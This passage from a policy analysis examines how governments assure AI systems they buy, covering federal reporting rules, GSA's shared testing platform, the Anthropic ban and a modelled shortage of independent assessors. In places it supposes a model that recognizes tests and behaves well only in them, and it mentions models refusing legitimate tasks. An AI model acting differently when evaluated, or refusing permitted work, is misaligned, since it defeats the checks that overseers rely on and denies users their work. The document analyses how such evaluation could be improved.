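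Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records-management system. These changes may well be correct, since software that drafts memos or sorts records doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system is an easy way to comply without testing it, so these decisions need as much scrutiny as waivers.

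The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories and didn't respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them through biometric matching. The department had limited operations during a partial government shutdown, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

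Waivers were rare. In the clearest example, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver was presumably unnecessary, because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

These reports are better evidence that the paperwork was done than that a tool is safe. A completed field shows that somebody addressed the requirement, but an outsider can't tell from it whether a tool missed one tumor in a hundred or one in ten.

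### Authorization to operate

A federal AI system also needs an authorization to operate. M-25-21 states that accepting the risk of an AI use and authorizing the information system don't replace each other.

Before authorizing a system, an official typically reviews its security controls, an assessor's findings on them, and a list of known weaknesses with plans to fix them. For the document assistant, the file might show that the vendor encrypts applications, that only caseworkers can log in, and that the system records every access. All of these controls could work while the assistant still invents an income figure whenever a pay slip is missing.

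The authorization helps when an agency limits a system's permissions to guard against misuse, because the security assessor can confirm that the limits work. But it does not help when the assistant does harm with access it is supposed to have, such as permission to fill in the income field. OMB tells agencies to update their authorization processes for AI where necessary. Agencies could require a new review when a vendor adds tools to a model, even if the network and the login rules stay the same.

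### Shared testing

Agencies could avoid much duplicate work by sharing tests, and M-25-21 directs them to reuse assessments of AI performance. The main attempt at this is USAi, which GSA launched as an "evaluation suite" where agencies could try AI models for free. According to MeriTalk, more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year.

Suppose each of those 85 agencies spent eight working days testing the same new model, for a total of 680 days. If GSA ran the common tests once in eight days and each agency spent two more on its own forms, the total would be 178. These numbers are invented, but the saving would be large even if they were somewhat wrong. A mistake in the shared test would affect all 85 agencies, so it would be worth having someone outside GSA check it.

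GSA has delivered a working platform. FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that agencies can rerun evaluations on a dashboard that shows how a model performs in certain uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't. According to GAO, GSA tests models for reliability before awarding multi-year USAi contracts.

Each agency is still responsible for the part of assurance that depends on its particular use. GSA hasn't recommended how often agencies should check for model drift. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that general guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until his team understood the use, and that GSA works with agencies case by case. He is probably right, but case-by-case help is harder to provide to 85 agencies than to 25.

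In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the government's AI testing center, then called CAISI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterward. These would be very useful to an agency without its own data scientists, but the announcement describes plans and contains no test results. According to *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, GSA didn't respond when FedScoop asked how it currently evaluates models, what rubric it would use and whether it would publish the assessments. Unless GSA publishes its methods, researchers can't point out a flawed test before dozens of agencies rely on it.

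A GSA official said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) that GSA would handle acquisition and testing issues for agencies as USAi moved to a paid model. Fees could give the testing steadier funding, but the small agencies that need the help most may be reluctant to pay.

The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence want their own shared tests for AI models. Under an effort called "Mystic Depot", they asked companies for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to AI models, runs tests on them and reports the results. They also asked for methods for writing benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. ExecutiveGov reports that the harness should test agents and simulate attacks, and that the benchmarks should be hard to game.

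One requirement is that the system measure whether people and AI working together do better than either alone. This would be valuable to civilian agencies too, because officials need to know it before relying on human review. Responses were due on March 24, 2026. The request shows what defense officials think they lack, but it isn't evidence that they have since obtained it.

### Three deployments

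VA officials retired SoKAT, the tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking, after determining that its improvement on existing solutions didn't justify the extra cost. This was the right comparison to make, because a tool can find real warning signs and still add little if another tool already finds them. But the officials told GAO that they hadn't documented any lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. The people running those purchases therefore couldn't learn which comparison had counted against SoKAT, or how close the decision had been.

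By contrast, FEMA kept a vendor for another 12 months despite weaknesses in its system for finding disaster damage in aerial or satellite imagery. Officials had found that the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

This could have been a good decision. After a hurricane, a rough map of damaged areas may help teams decide where to look first, and someone on the ground can correct it. The same errors would be much more serious if FEMA used the map to decide which families get money. FEMA didn't write down what it had told the vendor about accuracy, so staff in another region could use the same contract without knowing that the model had problems with certain homes and that they should restrict its use.

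Barcelona's city job service had little evidence about the commercial platform its analysts used to search for candidates. The Eticas audit couldn't establish whether the platform or the analysts had caused the lower shortlisting rate for women in one salary band.

The service could have responded to the problem without knowing its cause. It could have had a second analyst review shortlists in that salary band and kept using the platform as before for everything else. An official can often restrict a system's use on evidence that would be too weak to justify either banning it or declaring it sound.

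### The ban on Anthropic

Governments also stop using AI for reasons that have little to do with testing. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it buys for any lawful purpose. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and its main catalog, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*.

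The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. A California judge temporarily blocked the ban and one designation on March 26. By then, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, and ten more had contracts or used it through other companies, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

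In August the same judge ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the judge also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have cleared up if asked. This was a failure of assurance as well as a legal one, because an assessor would normally show the vendor the draft findings, partly to catch this kind of error.

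A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one in September to uphold the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model, which it had trained and could in theory update. The court also cited tasks the model had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those issues.

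Both concerns are reasonable for a buyer to raise. Agencies could measure how often a model refuses legitimate tasks and test each update before accepting it. But most vendors train or update the models they sell, so the first concern would apply to nearly any replacement too. Testing could not have settled the underlying dispute, which was about who may limit how the government uses a model.

Little public evidence shows how agencies assessed the models that replaced Claude. For a system like the document assistant, rerunning old tests might take eight working days, which fits easily into a six-month phase-out. Awarding a new contract could take much longer. An agency that rushed to meet the deadline might have replaced a system backed by some evidence with a model it had never tried on its own forms. A platform with several models makes switching easier if the agency has already tested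 a fallback.

Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on October 27, GSA and Anthropic announced a 40 percent discount on Claude usage for federal, state and local governments. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in place. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Anthropic was therefore an approved supplier to some civilian agencies and a security risk to the Pentagon, but a benefits office could not learn from either status how well Claude reads a pay slip.

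### The cost of delay

Refusing or delaying deployment also carries risks, because it leaves the current process in place, with its mistakes and queues. Veterans wait for benefit decisions, and disaster teams need damage maps within days. If an AI system would help, each month of delay for more testing harms the people who would have benefited, though they are harder to identify than a family whose income an AI assistant got wrong.

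An official could use a rough calculation to weigh the harm from delay against the risk of deploying without full assurance. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes on 3 percent of forms and the assistant on 1.5 percent. With 5,000 forms a week, each week of delay means 75 extra bad forms. An assessment that takes 18 working days would therefore lead to 270 extra bad forms if the assistant turns out to be fine.

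Suppose the assistant might have a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 10 percent, and that the assessment would find it. If the agency deployed without the assessment, the fault would produce 350 more bad forms a week than the agency has now, or 7,000 if it took 20 weeks to notice. On these invented numbers, waiting for the assessment is better if the chance of such a fault is above about 4 percent. If good monitoring would reveal the fault in four weeks, the total falls to 1,400 bad forms, and waiting is better only if the chance is above about 16 percent.

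An agency that monitors well and can suspend the system quickly therefore has a stronger case for starting early. The case is weaker for systems whose worst mistakes can't be reversed. An agency can correct a family's payment later, but finding a fault within four weeks doesn't help someone whose suicidal thoughts a tool has already missed.

The argument also depends on the system being better than what it replaces, and agencies often don't know whether it is. Whitman said GSA was still working out how to calculate the return on AI, and that questions about its effectiveness and effect on services were "very open". Vendors report large benefits. Anthropic, for example, cites a four-week pilot in which 71 percent of 34 Utah state developers reported saving at least 20 hours. But the participants estimated these savings themselves, and Business Today notes that nobody has independently verified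 Anthropic's examples. VA eventually decided that SoKAT wasn't worth the extra cost, so its benefits would not have justified hurrying.

Under M-25-21, an agency's impact assessment must already compare the AI with existing processes and consider the effects of both using and not using it. For a fair comparison, the benefits agency would have to measure its caseworkers' error rate as carefully as the assistant's, which it could do with the same 2,000 forms.

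## How the three obstacles worsen one another

In a real purchase, the benefits agency would face all three obstacles at once, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a more thorough test takes assessors longer, so its results arrive later and stay current for less time.

### An illustrative purchase

In a hypothetical purchase with invented numbers, an agency publishes a tender for a document assistant that gets 98 percent of forms right. It awards the contract six months later, and by then the vendor has replaced the model it demonstrated. The agency installs the replacement, version 1, and asks for an independent assessment of its accuracy, its security and its tendency to invent income figures. The assessment takes eight weeks, whereas testing accuracy alone might take 18 working days. Every suitable team is busy, so the work can't start for six weeks.

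The report arrives in week 14, after the assistant has processed 70,000 forms. The findings are good, but they apply only to the version in use until week 26, when the vendor switches to version 2. The vendor gives 30 days' notice but no early copy, and the assessor takes bookings only for systems it can already test, so the agency can't book a new assessment until version 2 is released, and then it joins the back of the queue.

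Version 2 lasts only ten weeks because its developer retires the underlying model. The assessor starts work in week 32 and is halfway through when version 3 arrives in week 36. The agency has had a current assessment result for 12 of the 36 weeks between installation and the second update.

If a version stays in service for T weeks, and its assessment takes A weeks including the wait, the covered share of its service is

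max(0, 1 − A/T).

For version 1, that is 1 − 14/26, or 46 percent. For version 2, the share is zero because the assessment takes longer than the version lasts. Four weeks' early access would have let the agency join the queue sooner and raised the figure for version 1 to 62 percent. The figure for version 2 would have stayed at zero, because the remaining ten weeks of waiting and work would still have taken up the version's whole time in service.

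The formula can understate the value of an assessment. It gives an old result no value once the version changes, although the new version may behave much like the old one. It also gives the assessor's work no value until the report is finished, although an assessor who found a serious fault in the second week would presumably call the agency. But the formula can also overstate an assessment's value. If the vendor let version 1 write to the case database in week 20, the report would describe the system in use for only six weeks, or 23 percent of its service.

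### How faster updates use up assessors

A team that takes eight weeks over each assessment, with no holidays or idle weeks, completes 6.5 a year. Suppose a government has 40 systems like the document assistant. If each has two versions a year, the government needs 80 assessments and 13 teams, rising to 160 assessments and 25 teams if each has four.

If the government has only ten teams, they can complete 65 assessments a year. With two versions a year, the teams can assess 81 percent of versions, and each result is current for 18 of 26 weeks if no assessment has to wait. Average coverage is then 56 percent at best. With four versions a year, they can assess only 41 percent, and each result is current for 5 of 13 weeks, so average coverage falls to 16 percent. Coverage falls this far because the teams assess a smaller share of versions and each result stays current for less time.

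Money is a constraint too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest kind of audit of an AI developer costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Even at $300,000 each, 80 assessments would cost $24 million a year and 160 would cost $48 million. Assessing a form reader should cost less than auditing a developer, but the US government's AI testing center has only $10 million a year for everything it does.

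A shortage can also make assessors less independent. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. A firm needs at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15 percent, and there are few leading AI developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Many experts also own shares in these companies. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit but allowing other team members to keep theirs if they disclose them.

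Assessors may be hardest to find for high-risk systems, where agencies need them most. A small firm that assesses such a system could face a lawsuit far larger than its fee, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such firms may rationally decline the work. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. This protection would have to leave somebody liable for the harm, or the public would bear the losses.

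### Why a current result may still be weak

During the 12 covered weeks, the agency has a report on the version it is using. Suppose the assistant made mistakes on 1.5 percent of typed forms in testing and invented no figures on 1,000 applications with missing pay slips. The error rate for typed forms is fairly reliable. But the assistant could still invent figures on as many as 0.3 percent of applications with missing pay slips, or 3 percent if it recognizes nine in ten tests as tests and never invents figures in those.

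It makes more sense to work out coverage for each claim than for a whole system. The agency may have 46 percent coverage for the claim about accuracy and almost none for the claim that the assistant never opens other families' files, if nobody has a convincing test for that. An official who sees a recent, signed report could easily think it supports both claims equally.

Time pressure probably makes this worse. An assessor with other customers waiting has to save time somewhere, and reading transcripts for signs of odd behavior is easy to cut because it is slow and no standard sets how much is enough. This is a guess about how assessors behave, but they clearly have an incentive to read less.

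### Methods, standards and training

When experts disagree about how to test a system, a standard is hard to write, and without one it is hard to train people or check that they are competent. Davis and colleagues note that outside auditors working under US aviation certification must complete training in a particular quality standard. By contrast, over half of the AI audit documents they reviewed did not specify an auditor's role, which they think probably reflects the lack of enforceable standards.

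The best evidence for the next part of the chain comes from Europe. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the EU's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. That month the standards bodies published one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality. The rest were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

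Late standards contributed to the delay in the law. In the preamble to the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, legislators cite late standards and the late establishment of national frameworks for governance and for assessing whether systems comply. When the European Commission proposed the change, it also reported delays in designating the bodies that would do the assessing. Standards and assessors were late at the same time, but neither document establishes that one delay caused the other.

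The claim that unsettled methods delayed the standards is also an inference, since slow committees or disagreements between companies could have delayed them too. The order of publication fits the inference, because a company can agree to keep good records without anyone agreeing on how to measure whether a model deceives people. But a single standard is weak evidence of a pattern.

Postponing the law could then reduce the demand for assessors. In April, before the amendment was final, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates would escape the rules unless their providers significantly modified them. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply from the end of 2030. A European benefits office could therefore buy an assistant in late 2027 and use it for about three years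 before these rules applied. Its vendor would also have a reason to describe every update as minor, when an assessor needs to know which updates are significant.

This may lead firms to train fewer people, which is again an inference, but a reasonable one. The UK government describes market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak, and it warns that outside firms may be unable to create suitable tools because they have a limited view of how developers build AI. If so, the problem is circular, since methods stay unsettled partly because the people who could improve them lack customers and access.

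### Scarce assessors and automated tests

A government with 160 assessments to do and ten teams will look for tests that software can run. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues for such tests. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, and Resaro sells AI testing. They argue that tailored, labor-intensive evaluations don't scale and that large organizations can afford them but small ones usually can't. They propose about 15 quality indicators for each use, which software can test repeatedly and a manager can read as grades from A to E.

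Resaro used this approach in 2026 for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, in what is probably the closest real parallel to the invented purchase. The ministry wanted a public chatbot to answer questions about the state's crime statistics, which it had published as a PDF of several hundred pages. It planned to launch the chatbot weeks before a state election, when a wrong answer about crime could have caused a scandal. Resaro tested the chatbot on 12 indicators, including factual accuracy, handling of misspelled questions and resistance to manipulation. The minister received a summary of the grades, and staff could look at individual prompts to see where the chatbot performed poorly.

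Resaro reports that the chatbot has since performed as expected. Resaro has an interest in saying so, but the example shows that an agency can get a useful test before launch. The agency could also repeat automated tests cheaply whenever the model changed.

Automated tests aren't necessarily shallow either. Resaro scored a legal research tool separately on whether it found the right documents and whether its answers matched the documents it found. The tool did well at matching its answers to the documents but poorly at finding the right ones. Its engineers would have learned much less about what to fix from a single accuracy score.

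Models may recognize automated tests, which often use similar wording and simulated tools. There is good evidence that some models can tell simulations from real conversations, but it is only a guess that they recognize automated tests more often than tests people write. The benefits agency can largely avoid this problem by automating a replay of old applications, which look like real work because they were real applications. An agency that wants to test an AI agent on a simulated network has no such easy substitute.

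Automation may also save less money than people expect. Brundage and colleagues think that it could make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem grow.

### Contracts without a measurable breach

Suppose the agency suspects that version 2 invents more income figures than version 1. It can suspend the assistant, but it will struggle to show that the vendor broke the contract unless both sides accept a way to measure these errors.

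The same difficulty may partly explain why GSA's final AI clause requires only reasonable efforts on accuracy. Jessica Tillipman commented in FedScoop that the earlier requirement was technically unworkable, which is evidence that weak measurement helped weaken the contract. Vendors also had commercial reasons to object, and civil liberties groups feared political misuse.

Other parts of the final clause also depend on measurement. The seven-day notice covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance, as FedScoop quotes it. If the agency and the vendor have no agreed test, they can disagree about both uses of "material". The vendor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it, according to MeriTalk, but a vendor that never measures how often its product invents figures is unlikely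 to learn of a violation.

This could in turn slow improvements to tests. A vendor that risks losing money over a measured failure has a reason to help develop a fair measure, while one that owes only reasonable efforts may prefer to keep the measure vague. No direct evidence shows that this is happening. An agency can partly avoid the problem by putting its own accuracy target in the order, if it has someone who knows how to write one.

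### Dependence on the vendor

By week 36, caseworkers have used the assistant for eight months and the agency may have moved staff to other work. If the agency now asks for the vendor's internal error log, it has less bargaining power than it would have had during the tender, because the vendor knows the agency can't easily leave. During the tender, however, the agency knew less about what to ask for.

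The vendor may in turn depend on the model's developer for information about security incidents and model changes, as Legal 500 points out. Changing vendors can also leave an agency without records of past errors that its next assessor would find useful. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final GSA clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of data outputs, so the agency may not get these records unless it asked for them in the order.

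There is good evidence that contractors depend on developers, but it is an inference that this dependence makes agencies ask for less access, and some facts point the other way. GSA's clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms despite industry objections. The ban on Anthropic, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts, showed that the government is willing to stop using a leading developer. But a benefits office negotiating over an error log can't threaten a company with a government-wide ban.

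An assessor can still discourage vendors from refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. If the vendor won't show its error log, the report would treat its handling of errors as unproven and say why. The agency could also ask for more test queries in place of access, the kind of trade that Goyal and colleagues suggest, if queries can answer its question.

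### One remedy at a time, and all together

The table applies several remedies to the invented government with 40 systems, comparing versions that last 26 weeks with versions that last ten. The wait stays at six weeks unless a remedy removes it. With shared results, the 40 systems use eight underlying models, and half of the eight weeks' work concerns only the model. One team does that half once for each version of a model while other teams test the individual systems.

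| Remedy | Coverage, 26-week versions | Coverage, 10-week versions | Teams needed, 26-week versions | Teams needed, 10-week versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0% | 13 | 32 |
| Four weeks' early access | 62% | 0% | 13 | 32 |
| Enough assessors to end the wait | 69% | 20% | More than 13 | More than 32 |
| Shared results | 62% | 0% | 8 | 20 |
| Better tests that take 12 weeks | 31% | 0% | 19 | 48 |
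| All four | 85% | 60% | More than 9 | More than 23 |

Hiring more assessors helps, but an assessment that takes eight weeks and starts on release day can cover at most 69 percent of a version's 26 weeks in use. Ending the wait for an assessment team also takes more than 13 teams, because 13 would be busy 95 percent of the time and a queue would form whenever several vendors released updates together. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, because they already have many of the technical skills. They also want regular public reports on auditing capacity, because demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

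**Slower updates** help more than any other single remedy in this example. If versions last 26 weeks instead of ten, coverage rises from zero to 46 percent and the number of teams falls from 32 to 13. An agency can get part of this benefit without the developer's help by skipping versions. Skipping every second ten-week version would give it 30 percent coverage, but it would also go longer without improvements and security fixes. It also can't keep using a hosted model after the developer switches it off.

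If a more convincing test of the assistant's tendencies adds four weeks, coverage falls to 31 percent and the government needs six more teams. An agency might still prefer the more convincing test. For a tool that looks for signs of suicidal thinking, eight weeks of coverage backed by strong evidence may be more valuable than 12 weeks backed by evidence nobody trusts.

Sharing test results among agencies cuts the number of teams by more than a third, but coverage of ten-week versions stays at zero as long as each agency waits six weeks for its own part of the work. Sharing also spreads any mistake in the shared test to every agency that uses the results.

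The remedies work much better together. In the last row, the longer alignment test is part of the shared work, so one team does the extra four weeks once for each model. For 26-week versions, the longer test adds about one team to the eight that sharing requires. Without sharing, it would add six to the original 13. Early access also helps more when an assessor is ready to start on the first day. With ten-week versions, neither early access nor sharing gives any coverage alone, but the full combination gives 60 percent.

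The percentages depend on invented inputs, and different inputs could change the order of the remedies. The interaction between the remedies depends less on those inputs, because waiting, testing and updating all take time from the same weeks. A government could also fail to achieve any of these remedies, since early access requires a cooperative developer and sharing requires agencies to use similar models.

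An agency can also use assessors' time for work that stays useful when the system's version changes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests, based on early trials of its own assurance framework, that when resources are scarce, assurance may be most valuable near the start of a project, especially while people are still deciding what the system is for. Before the tender, an assessor could help the benefits agency choose its accuracy target, collect handwritten forms for the test and decide whether the assistant needs access to the case database at all. The trials provide only initial evidence, and early advice can't show how a later model behaves.

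### Whether low-risk uses escape

Many government uses of AI don't need independent assurance. If a chatbot drafts the minutes of a staff meeting, someone who attended can correct them, and an independent assessment would cost more than the mistakes. GSA's clause already exempts products in which a language model is incidental. Partnership on AI and Resaro accept that an internal chatbot probably needs less resistance to malicious prompts than a public one.

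Leaving out low-risk systems would make the shortage much more manageable. Suppose only 10 of the 40 systems can seriously harm someone. If each system has two versions a year, the government would need four teams for those 10, compared with 13 for all 40. With four versions a year, it would need seven teams, compared with 25.

But the remaining ten systems are probably the hardest to assess. If each assessment takes 16 weeks, the work requires seven teams when each system has two versions a year and 13 teams when each has four. With a six-week wait, a finished assessment would cover only 15 percent of the life of a 26-week version and none of the life of a 13-week version. These are also the systems for which officials most want to know about rare or hidden behavior, which current tests measure badly.

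Someone also has to decide which systems are low-risk and notice when that changes. The document assistant might start as a tool that suggests values for a caseworker to check. If caseworkers get used to accepting every suggestion, the assistant largely determines what goes into a family's record, even though the vendor hasn't changed anything. An agency could catch this by repeating the test with planted figures every month, which would take very little of an assessor's time and show when an exempted use needs a full assessment.
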